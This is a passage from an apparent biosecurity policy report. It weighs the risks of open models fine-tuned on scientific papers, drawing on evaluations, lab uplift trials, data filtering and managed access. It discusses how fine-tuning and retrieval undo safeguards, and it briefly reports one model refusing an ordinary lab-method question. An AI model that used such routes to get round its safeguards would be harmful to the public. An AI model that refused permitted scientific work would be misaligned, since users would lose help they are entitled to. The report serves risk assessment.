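
The premise is plausible for published papers. The base developer can get the same journals, and OpenAI also had material prepared by specialists that an ordinary user could not easily reproduce. A collection of a million papers is far larger than the evaluators' training sets, which Wallace and colleagues describe as relatively small and incomplete, but most papers in such a collection are unrelated to the skills that a hazard test measures.

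Some indirect evidence suggests that the volume of text matters little. OpenAI had roughly halved several sources of biology text in gpt-oss's original training but not in o4-mini's, yet the two models scored about the same on biology once OpenAI had trained both to stop refusing. Wallace and colleagues take this as a hint that further pretraining on biology might bring no quick gains. It is only a hint, because the models differed in other ways and nobody ran the further pretraining, which they list as a limitation of the study. Since many literature models are made by continued pretraining, OpenAI's bound would have to cover a kind of training that OpenAI did not test.

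The base developer's worst-case fine-tuning test does not set an upper bound for models trained on proprietary laboratory records, because no outside evaluator could have trained on those records. A drug company's notebooks, for example, hold years of unpublished results, including the failures that papers leave out. The records may well concern nothing hazardous, but the test gives no information about them either way. If the company keeps the model private, there is no release to worry about. If it publishes the weights, people who never had access to the notebooks get whatever the model learned from them, and only the company can test for this beforehand.

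#### The evaluators were at least as skilled

For gpt-oss, this looks like the safest of the five. Few groups can match OpenAI's training system, and a laboratory that applies low-rank adaptation to a small model falls far short of it. At an assumed $3 an hour, even the 37,000 processor-hours of ether0's final training stage would cost about $111,000, well below the budget OpenAI gave its adversary.

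A fine-tuned model's performance depends on more than skill in training models, though. Preparing ether0's training problems took knowledge of chemistry as well as machine learning, and a base developer's staff may be stronger in machine learning but weaker in chemistry. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they gave their model only basic tools, and that specialised software or a more elaborate set-up might have improved its performance.

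Outside users may also beat the evaluators' result simply by making more attempts. Evaluators train a model once or a few times, while the public may train it thousands of times. Suppose 100 outside attempts match the evaluators' own on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 100 should score about 5 points higher. OpenAI's copy roughly equalled o3 on SecureBio's tests, so a copy that scored 5 points higher would beat o3. In practice, most outside attempts will be less skilled than OpenAI's, and hardly any will aim at the skills in question, so the gap is probably smaller. Still, a single training run can't support the premise as worded, that no later user does better.

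The premise fails when evaluators make little effort. Thinking Machines trained Inkling to comply with requests but reported no attempt to make it more knowledgeable. Meta tried different instructions to get the best performance from Code World Model but did no extra training. In both cases, a competent graduate student could easily exceed the evaluators' effort.

#### Methods do not improve

OpenAI's August 2025 bound for gpt-oss reflects the fine-tuning methods available then, but people can apply newer methods to the same weights. In 2026, Kaplan and colleagues published a method for teaching a model new facts with little forgetting. Nobody has shown that it would raise gpt-oss's scores on a hazard test, but it reduces one of the drawbacks of specialising a model.

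The premise is reasonable for a model derived by ordinary means within a few months of the test. It becomes weaker every year after that, and nobody could really check it at the time of release. A base developer can repair it only by repeating the exercise. Because the weights are fixed, the developer can fine-tune the same model again with current methods and measure how far *M* has moved. A worse result would come too late to stop the release, but the developer could use it to warn the people who maintain other defences and to correct the baseline for the next model.

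Better surrounding software raises the same problem without any new training. A derived model from 2025 may do more in 2026 because people have built better tools for it to use.

#### The tests covered the relevant subfield

OpenAI's tests suit a model trained on virology papers reasonably well, but the three assessments provide almost no evidence about a model trained on chemistry papers. OpenAI tested only biology, while Reflection AI and Meta each used one public set of 408 multiple-choice chemistry questions and did no worst-case training. None of the assessments shows whether the chemistry group's model is better than its base at practical chemistry.

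Abilities often rise together in general models, so a model that stays below the threshold in biology will probably do so in chemistry. A defender of the bound could cite this pattern, but specialisation can break it, as ether0's uneven results showed. A broad test of the base model can therefore reveal less about a fine-tuned version as its training becomes narrower.

By METR's tally, OpenAI did not take up most of the recommendations for further tests. Adding tests is cheap compared with the training. A base developer that has already paid for a copy specialised in biology could at least run it on existing chemistry tests and say which subfields it has left out.

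#### The comparison models stay the same

This premise is certainly false, but that mostly does not weaken the finding of little added risk. The premise matters only for marginal risk, because a threshold like High stays fixed when another developer releases a better model. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss scored 40.7% on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test. In Reflection AI's tests, which used a revised set of questions, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%. If the two versions are about equally hard, a model derived from gpt-oss would now have to gain about 16 points to lead open-weight models in virology. It would have needed a much smaller gain in August 2025, so the finding is more secure now than it was then.

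The baseline can also fall, because providers can withdraw closed models or strengthen their safeguards. If they have done so since OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, people who relied on a closed model may now have only open ones. A specialised open model would then add more to what they can do than it did when OpenAI made the comparison.

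## What human uplift trials show and how far they carry over

Human uplift trials measure how much more often people succeed with a model than without it, which benchmarks cannot do. The largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices, but it was too small to rule out a large one. A later analysis found that many participants had followed plans that could not have worked. Nobody appears to have published an uplift trial of a model fine-tuned on scientific literature, or any uplift trial in chemistry. The existing results therefore apply to fine-tuned models only under conditions that often don't hold.

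### How the trials work

In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both groups the same task. One group can use only the internet, while the other can also use a language model. Uplift is the difference between the groups' results, usually given in percentage points or as a ratio. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use a chatbot might be more experienced or persistent than the rest, and researchers could mistake the resulting difference for an effect of the model.

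Uplift trials can score participants on a written plan, a set of answers or laboratory work. Experts grade plans by judgement, and a plan can earn good marks even if its author couldn't carry it out. Answers are easier to mark, but each covers one decision, whereas a real project involves hundreds. In a laboratory trial, researchers test what the participants made. This is the closest measure of the chance of success in the formula for added risk, but it takes months and a supervised laboratory, so there has been only one large trial of this kind.

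### Early trials of planning

Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND published one of the first trials in 2024. Small teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with one of two language models and some with only the internet. The plans did not differ significantly in viability. Teams with one model scored slightly below the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly above. The models were public versions that refused some requests, so the results reflected their safeguards as well as their knowledge.

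OpenAI's trial, also from 2024, used a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. Half of the 100 participants were PhD-level experts and half were students. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Anthropic ran planning trials of its own models in 2025, each with only about eight to ten people. The company found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. In an earlier trial that year, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A 2026 trial with 33 PhD-level biologists found a clearer effect. Participants with AI models earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, though graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

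Uplift in planning seems to have grown as models improved. But the trials used different tasks, participants and safeguards, so they cannot show how fast it grew.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the US non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025 to test whether models help novices with laboratory work. The trial had 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. Seventy-six could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the best models then available from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that companies use to block hazardous exchanges.

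Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA measurement. Together these model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers set goals but provided no protocols. Apart from safety training, participants received only four hours of instruction in using language models, before they were assigned to groups. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

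The main outcome was completing the middle three tasks, which the researchers call the core sequence. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed it. With so few successes, chance could easily have reversed the order. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

Other measures mostly favoured the models, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall trend as positive, though not statistically significant. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final one in molecular cloning.

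The cell culture difference became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions. This result is weaker evidence than it may appear, because it is one of several comparisons and because dropping people after assignment reduces the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in success to more than a 2.5-fold increase.

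### How small an effect the trial could detect

A rough calculation shows how little the main result can rule out. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the success rate with the internet only, *p*<sub>1</sub> the rate with a model, and *n* the number of people in each group. A trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, if the difference is about

*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub> = 2.49 × √[(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) + *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))/*n*]

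With *p*<sub>0</sub> at 6.6% and 76 people per group, *p*<sub>1</sub> is about 20%. The models would have had to triple the success rate, giving about 15 successes instead of five, for the trial to be likely to detect the effect. This agrees reasonably well with Hong and colleagues' own estimates of about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

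The table applies the same formula to other effects on the core sequence.

| True effect of the model | Success rate with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 9.2% | About 1,300 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | About 250 |
| 3 times | 19.7% | About 80 |

The trial was less sensitive than the researchers had planned. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and at those rates 75 people per group would have been enough to detect the difference. In a companion study, experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both forecasts were too high for both groups, mainly because cloning and virus production proved harder than expected.

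The trial was much more sensitive on cell culture, where over half the internet group succeeded. With the same 153 people, it had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 55% to about 74%, a factor of 1.3. A trial meant to compare two similar models should therefore use tasks that about half its participants can complete.

Even a precise estimate of uplift would not convert directly into an estimate of risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a judgement, but a smaller increase in outbreak risk makes sense because many outbreaks would not depend on a novice with a chatbot. Active Site's participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have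 to obtain their own materials. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) describes tests of this kind as snapshots, since the whole path to an attack is hard to test.

### Why models helped more with questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the same month that Active Site published its results. They gave 57 novices difficult questions and computer tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no science background and alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each did only one or the other.

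Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to about 17% with them, a little over threefold. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the change. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices using models scored 28% and experts scored 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Recent models scored 55% to 61% without human help. The comparison is uneven because those models are newer than the ones the novices used, but even the best model in the test's original study clearly outscored the assisted novices. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that models alone often outscored novices using them. Some participants evidently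 failed to get the right answer from a model that could have given it, or got the right answer and rejected it.

The two trials used many of the same models, so the tasks, rather than the models' ability, explain why one effect was so much larger. In a benchmark question, an expert has already stated the problem precisely, and a novice can paste it into a chatbot. At the bench, the novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge the reply. A laboratory project also fails if any necessary step fails, so help with some steps may not change the final result.

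How much a model can improve scores also depends on how well novices do without one. Novices with only the internet answered about 5% of Zhang and colleagues' questions correctly, which left a lot of room for improvement. In the laboratory, 55% of novices succeeded at cell culture with only the internet, which left less room. A high baseline does not explain the result for the core sequence, however, because almost everyone failed it with or without a model.

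### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

People who find the laboratory result reassuring often attribute it to novices' lack of tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words and usually comes from practice or working beside someone experienced. If that is mainly what novices lack, a better-informed chatbot will not help them much. This argument is weaker if the novices failed because the chatbot misinformed them.

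In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined this for SecureBio and RAND using the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. For molecular cloning, participants had to choose materials and a method at the computer before doing any work by hand. Of the 77 participants with access to models, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones, according to the original analysis. Only 12 succeeded, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to have stopped most of the others.

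The notebooks suggested otherwise, since many people had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 people used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, a rate of 41%, which is about twice the 21% that the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models had often given incorrect advice, particularly in reply to poorly written prompts. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

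These counts allow a crude estimate of how much each problem mattered. Let *a* be the share of people who start with a workable plan and *h* the share of those who then carry it out successfully. The success rate among people who attempt the task is

*s* = *a* × *h* = (29/60) × (12/29) = 20%

If all 60 participants had had a workable plan and *h* had stayed at 41%, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. If everyone's hands-on work had been perfect but the plans had not improved, 29 would have succeeded. By this estimate, poor plans and hands-on errors held people back about equally in this task. The estimate probably overstates the benefit of better advice, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and the others might have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with the right plan.

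Other evidence from the trial is also mixed. The models made the most obvious mistakes in cloning, which was also where the model group did worst relative to the internet group. Models seemed to help most with cell culture, for which participants got usable step-by-step instructions. This suggests that the quality of advice matters. On the other hand, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. People who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture, and 17 of the 29 people with a workable cloning plan still failed.

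In a 2025 RAND paper summarised in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), Brent and McKelvey reject the idea that tacit knowledge reliably prevents people from making biological weapons. They argue that tacit knowledge consists of separate abilities, and that a model can give written guidance on many of them. Their main historical example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training but taught himself the chemistry to build a bomb, largely from online sources, by solving problems as they arose.

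The example refutes the claim that an untrained person can never do such work alone. It is much weaker evidence of how often such people succeed, because Brent and McKelvey chose a case in which someone did. The trial is better evidence of how often novices succeed. More than half of those with only the internet mastered cell culture, which the researchers had expected to depend on mentoring, but almost nobody finished the core sequence. Tasks evidently vary widely in how much tacit knowledge they require, so the need for such knowledge is a poor basis for a general assurance about laboratory work.

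### What better advice would mean for a specialised model

If mistaken advice held novices back, a more accurate model should help them, and fine-tuning on a field's papers might produce one. But the estimate above shows that the benefit could be small if the general model already gives most users a workable plan. Suppose a general model gives 48% of users a workable plan and a specialised one does so for 75%. With *h* at 41%, success rises from 20% to 31%. If the general model already gives 95% of users a workable plan, even a perfect specialised model raises success only from 39% to 41%.

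General models seem to be moving towards the second case. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes the 2025 models made and cope better with poor prompts. Their analysis therefore gives more reason to worry about general models than the original trial did, but it also means a specialised model would have less to add. Someone would still have to repeat the trial to confirm that the better advice leads to more successes.

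Fine-tuning can improve a small, inaccurate base model more, but that matters little to a user with access to a stronger general model. A derived model adds the most where its training corrects mistakes that the best general models still make. No trial has looked for such a case, though Hong and colleagues say their results do not cover systems such as Biomni Lab, a newer system specialised in biology that they say makes significantly fewer errors.

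Fine-tuning can also make a model overconfident, as it did with the medical Llama. This particularly affects novices, since an expert might notice a confidently stated mistake. A model's usefulness therefore depends both on its accuracy and on whether the user can tell when to distrust it.

### When a trial of a general chatbot applies

The Active Site trial's result carries over to another model only if the users, the model's refusals and accuracy, and the comparison group are all similar enough to those in the trial. A university group that has fine-tuned an open model on chemistry papers would need to show this before citing the trial as evidence that its model is harmless.

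The trial tested novices, and results for trained people could be quite different. No published laboratory trial has measured uplift for trained people. They ask better questions and recognise more errors, so they may get more from a model, as OpenAI's experts appeared to in 2024, but they also need less help. In the earlier hypothetical example of marginal risk, five attempts by trained groups contributed as much added risk as 100 attempts by amateurs. A result for novices is little help in estimating the trained groups' share.

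It is easier to find trials that match open models on refusals. The models in Active Site's trial ran without safety classifiers, so they were closer to an open model with weakened safeguards than to an ordinary chatbot account. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Trials such as RAND's in 2024 don't match, because refusals hindered participants. A derived model that refuses less could provide more uplift than those trials found, even without additional knowledge.

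Refusals also differ between current models on ordinary scientific work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes an informal test with one question about a laboratory method. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. An expert gave Claude Opus 5's answer 75% and gave 85% to the answers from two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at their highest settings. This is an anecdote, with one question and one grader, but it shows why results for a closed model might not carry over to an open one.

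Similar accuracy is the condition that most often fails, and a derived model can be either less or more accurate than the models in the trial. A typical derived model with 8 billion parameters is probably less accurate on most tasks, so the trial would overstate how much it can help a novice. It may also lack abilities that participants relied on. For example, 60% of the model group uploaded images, which a text-only model cannot read, and ether0 cannot hold a conversation. But a derived model could be more accurate on a narrow task, and one made from a large open model of 2026 could be better overall than the 2025 models. RAND found the abilities of the open models it tested quite comparable to those of frontier models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

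The biggest obstacle to applying these results to derived models is the comparison group. Active Site compared people who had language models with people who had none. Measuring a derived model's marginal risk requires a comparison with people who already have its base model and the same papers. Suppose novices were 1.5 times as likely to succeed with a derived model as with the internet alone. Fine-tuning would account for the whole gain if the base model had no effect, but it would have improved their chances by only about 7% if the base model alone made them 1.4 times as likely to succeed. A trial with an internet-only control group cannot distinguish these cases.

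The published trials all concern biology, which is a further reason their results may not carry over to chemistry. Both fields involve following procedures and finding out why they failed, but novices may make different mistakes in chemistry, and models may give different advice. Reflection AI's small planning trial did compare two open models, Beam and Kimi K3, but both were general-purpose models, and the scores were too low to reveal a difference between them.

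### A trial suited to derived models

The right trial would use harmless tasks that exercise the same general skills, such as following an unfamiliar procedure from an undergraduate teaching laboratory and working out why it gave a bad result. The organisers would choose tasks that about half the participants can complete with the base model. All participants would have internet access. The table lists the groups a full version of the trial would need.

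| Tools in addition to the internet | Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | | |
| Base model | Internet only | Uplift from a general model |
| Base model with searchable papers | Base model | Value of the papers |
| Derived model with the same papers | Base model with the papers | Value of the fine-tuning |
| Best open model with the same papers | Internet only | Uplift from what is already available |
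| Best open model and derived model, both with the papers | Best open model with the papers | What the release adds for a well-equipped user |

A group that can run only one comparison should isolate the effect of fine-tuning by comparing the base model with the fine-tuned model and letting both search the papers. The organisers can put the two models behind the same interface so that participants don't know which one they have. Active Site's design doesn't allow this, because people always know whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they try.

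The last comparison is closer to marginal risk, because people can add a new tool to the ones they have. It also tests whether a novice knows when to use the specialised model. A derived model that is better at one step helps only if the user relies on it for that step and does not rely on it for others.

Such a trial would be expensive. It would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60%, or about 130 in each group for an improvement from 50% to 65%. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. At that rate, a trial with 600 participants would cost about $7.5 million. Shorter tasks would greatly reduce the cost, as would having each person try several tasks, some with each model. METR suggests that AI companies could pool money for such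 trials or that government AI safety institutes could run them. A university chemistry group could not run one for every model it fine-tunes.

To decide more cheaply which derived models deserve a trial, evaluators could collect the questions novices ask during harmless laboratory work, including vague and badly worded ones, and put them to both models with the same papers available. Experts who do not know which model wrote each reply would then judge whether following it would work. If the replies are equally good, a large difference in the laboratory is unlikely. If the derived model's advice is clearly better on some kind of problem, the evaluators would know which tasks to include in a trial with people.

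## Data exclusion and access limits borrowed from biological and chemical models

Developers can also limit a model's hazards without measuring them first, by leaving dangerous material out of its training data or by restricting who can use it. Only a few developers of biological design models, which work with DNA and protein sequences instead of prose, have done one or both. These practices may be harder to apply to a language model trained on scientific papers, because they depend on properties of sequence data that scientific prose lacks.

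### Leaving viruses out of sequence models

The Arc Institute left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data for its DNA model, Evo 2. EvolutionaryScale similarly filtered viral and other pathogen-related sequences from the training data for the open version of its protein model, ESM3. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that these exclusions made ESM3 noticeably worse on tests about viruses and caused Evo 2 to do poorly on prediction tasks involving viruses that infect humans. These losses were intentional, but they make the models less useful for vaccine research.

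*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) and related studies found that an ability targeted by data exclusion can partly return, or be present in the filtered model anyway. Excluding data may therefore make an open sequence model harder to misuse, but it doesn't prove the model is safe.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling pathogen data before AI developers can get them. They would sort the data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4 by how much each type of data would probably add to a model's dangerous abilities. The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Access rules would become stricter at each higher level, and the most sensitive data would stay inside secure computing facilities. Approved scientists would send their code to the facility and receive only checked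 results, and they could not take away the weights of a model trained on high-hazard data. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way, though not for large AI training runs.

The proposal covers only newly created data, and Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen during a serious outbreak. The proposal assumes that data mainly give a model abilities closely related to the information they contain. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels would need revision if models can generalise from less specific data. Data controls would make open release easier to defend if the assumption holds, because people who download a model could not get the data needed to make it dangerous.

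More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. A RAND report of August 2026 recommends nine measures against AI-enabled attacks, including protecting biological data and tools. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* notes the objection that restricting public data could slow science. Steph Guerra, the RAND report's lead author, told Axios she wants large new projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access that limits the most easily misused datasets to legitimate scientists.

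### Grading tools and checking users

Access limits for biological models were developed alongside data exclusion. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), distinguished safeguards built into a tool from managed access, which controls who can use the tool and how. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), also for NTI, treats managed access as the foundation because anyone with a complete copy of a model can remove the built-in safeguards. The framework has four risk levels.

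| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

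At level 2, the check could simply confirm an email address and an institutional affiliation. At level 4, someone would also verify the project, for example by reading grant documents or contacting a colleague. Hosted access needs less checking because the host can watch for unusual use and refuse requests. It can also reach more people, since many scientists lack the computers or skills to run a large model themselves.

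Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, on Google DeepMind's servers, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. EvolutionaryScale provides ESM3 through a hosted interface and releases a smaller version openly for academic research. Both companies may have commercial as well as safety reasons for these limits, so the limits do not show how much developers worry about misuse.

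User checks can also exclude legitimate scientists. Carter and Butchello note that common signs of legitimacy favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A small laboratory may also struggle to keep checking users after the person who built the model has left. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to support shared hosting platforms.

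Any tiered system needs a way to decide how hazardous a tool is. In 2025, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 advanced tools for their Global Risk Index. They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning case-by-case follow-up is needed, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The observatory, still in development, will update such ratings continuously and let developers assess their own tools, though RAND says the self-assessment will not certify safety. Carter and Butchello find that no best practice yet exists for assigning risk levels, and that developers' own reviews have been ad hoc.

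### How many developers follow the norms

Hardly any developers outside the large AI companies report taking these precautions. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including general-purpose frontier language models. Only 3.2% have any documented safeguard, and 2.5% have a documented pre-release risk assessment. More than half of the models with documented safeguards are frontier language models. Of all the other models, 1.4% have a documented safeguard.

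Data exclusion is rarer still. Epoch AI reports that 35% of the specialised biological models with safeguards were trained on filtered data. Its percentages are consistent with six models out of 17. The well-known models Evo 2 and ESM3 are exceptions in having filtered training data.

The figures are low partly because many biological models are harmless. A model that predicts whether a drug will dissolve may have no dangerous data to exclude. Safeguards matter more for the most hazardous tools, and the Global Risk Index's findings on those are more worrying. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the tools the index classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source, which would be eight of the 13 rated Red. The index found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was.

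Epoch AI may have missed some safeguards. It used a language model to extract most of the information from papers, and its staff checked every entry that reported a safeguard but not every entry that reported none. It also has little information about models that drug companies keep private. Even if it missed as many safeguards as it found, safeguards would still be rare.

A university group therefore can't assume that its base model has been filtered or reviewed, even in the field where these norms began. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database is itself fine-tuned from an existing model.

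### Filtering what a language model reads

The best-known test of data exclusion in language models is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering was ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than the best safeguards added after training. This makes sense because refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, while a filtered model still has to learn it.

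The filter also required less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it discarded many harmless documents, but O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of abilities unrelated to the filtered material. However, a biologist choosing a base model cares most about the abilities closest to that material. O'Brien and Casper each worked on both papers, so Casper and colleagues' assessment is not independent.

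The protection failed when the researchers gave a filtered model the missing information to read. Excluding data from training therefore limits what a model can answer from memory more than what it can do with a search tool.

Filtering has also produced inconsistent results. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss, for example, made little apparent difference to the model's biology scores. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on how developers filter the data, but developers often don't publish how much they removed. Someone choosing a base model may therefore be unable to tell whether its developer's filtering worked.

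Later studies have extended *Deep Ignorance* more than they have replicated it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trained models on Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. It compared a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, with a strict one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It also tested a method that concentrates the unwanted knowledge in one part of the network during training and then erases that part. For any given loss of other knowledge, this method removed more biology than either filter. In a separate, artificial test, the aim was to remove one language from a model trained on short stories in two languages. The method again worked better than filtering when some of the text was mislabelled. Mislabelling will be common in any large collection of text, so this advantage would matter if it also holds for scientific subjects.

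In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether active suppression during pretraining works better than filtering alone, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. While training a model on filtered text, they repeatedly adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text. A billion-weight model trained this way then needed more than 20 times as much further training on medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting text it was supposed to know, though this trade-off improved with model size.

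These results suggest that developers can make some knowledge much harder to acquire after release. Casper and colleagues caution that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically aim only to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. However, people who fine-tune a model on scientific literature may already have planned to do much of that work.

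Suppose it takes 10 million tokens of medical text to bring a filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one, and suppression raises this to 200 million. These figures are invented, but the twentyfold ratio is close to Glarou and Jaggi's result. The higher requirement might stop someone with little data or computing power. But a medical research group fine-tuning on a million papers of 8,000 tokens each would reach 200 million tokens after 25,000 papers. It would then have undone the suppression of medical knowledge without trying to defeat a safeguard.

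The example exaggerates the problem for narrow hazards, because only a tiny fraction of a medical collection would concern the suppressed subject. But developers can't solve the problem by suppressing a whole science, because a base model that resists learning medicine is a poor choice for a medical laboratory. Narrower suppression may not last as long. Casper and colleagues conclude from current studies that filtering entire scientific fields creates more durable safeguards than filtering niche topics. Their evidence on niche topics comes from a sequence model, so it is uncertain whether the same is true of language models.

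### Why scientific papers are harder to exclude

A sequence database usually records which organism each sequence came from, so a developer can remove a whole group of viruses with a simple rule. The rule also removes many harmless sequences, but it is easy to state and check. Papers have no equivalent label, and hazardous knowledge may be spread across methods papers that were written for legitimate purposes and are mostly about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites earlier work that often found unwanted text in otherwise harmless documents. The argument for filtering individual tokens is that removing whole documents discards this harmless material too.

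Rare material is hard to find even with an accurate document filter. Suppose a developer wants to exclude 1,000 papers from a collection of a million, and a filter catches 95% of those papers but wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Papers removed | Papers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Papers the developer wants to exclude | 950 | 50 |
| All other papers | 19,980 | 979,020 |

The filter would discard 21 harmless papers for every paper it was meant to remove. The losses would amount to 2% of the collection and would probably be concentrated in neighbouring subjects such as vaccines and toxicology, where scientists may most want the model's help. The 50 papers the filter missed might repeat much of what was in the 950 it removed. A lower threshold would catch more of them but would also remove more harmless papers.

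Published papers also remain available after a developer excludes them from training. Bloomfield and colleagues can propose controls on new pathogen data because nobody has released those data yet, but journals cannot recall papers that libraries and readers already hold. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a filtered model will be able to use an excluded paper if someone supplies it in the prompt. For individual facts, public availability therefore largely defeats the purpose of exclusion, although retrieval is not equivalent to training for every skill.

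Another problem is that the base developer filters the training data, but a different group later chooses the papers for fine-tuning. Careful selection of those papers will not remove what the model has already learned from unfiltered data, and if the base data was filtered, an unfiltered collection of papers may restore some of what the developer left out. Exclusion fully protects a derived model only when both groups filter for the same hazards. The fine-tuning group would need to know the base developer's criteria, but the developer might keep them private to avoid drawing attention to the excluded material.

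A sequence model's output is also easier to check than advice. A program can compare a proposed DNA sequence with known pathogens, as many DNA suppliers do with orders. No comparable program can reliably judge advice, because its risk depends on who receives it and what they already know. The same explanation of how to keep a sample clean could help a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. The chemistry model ether0 falls between these cases, because a host could compare the molecules it proposes with a list of controlled chemicals. But a user running an open-weight model can leave out such a check.

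Managed access also works less well for models made from public components. Carter and Butchello point out that if a model's code and training data are public, a skilled user with enough computing power can build an equivalent model. For a model derived from open weights and published papers, the remaining obstacle is the cost of fine-tuning, which can be small. Limiting the release to identifiable users would deter people who cannot do the training themselves, but it would also keep other scientists from checking the work.

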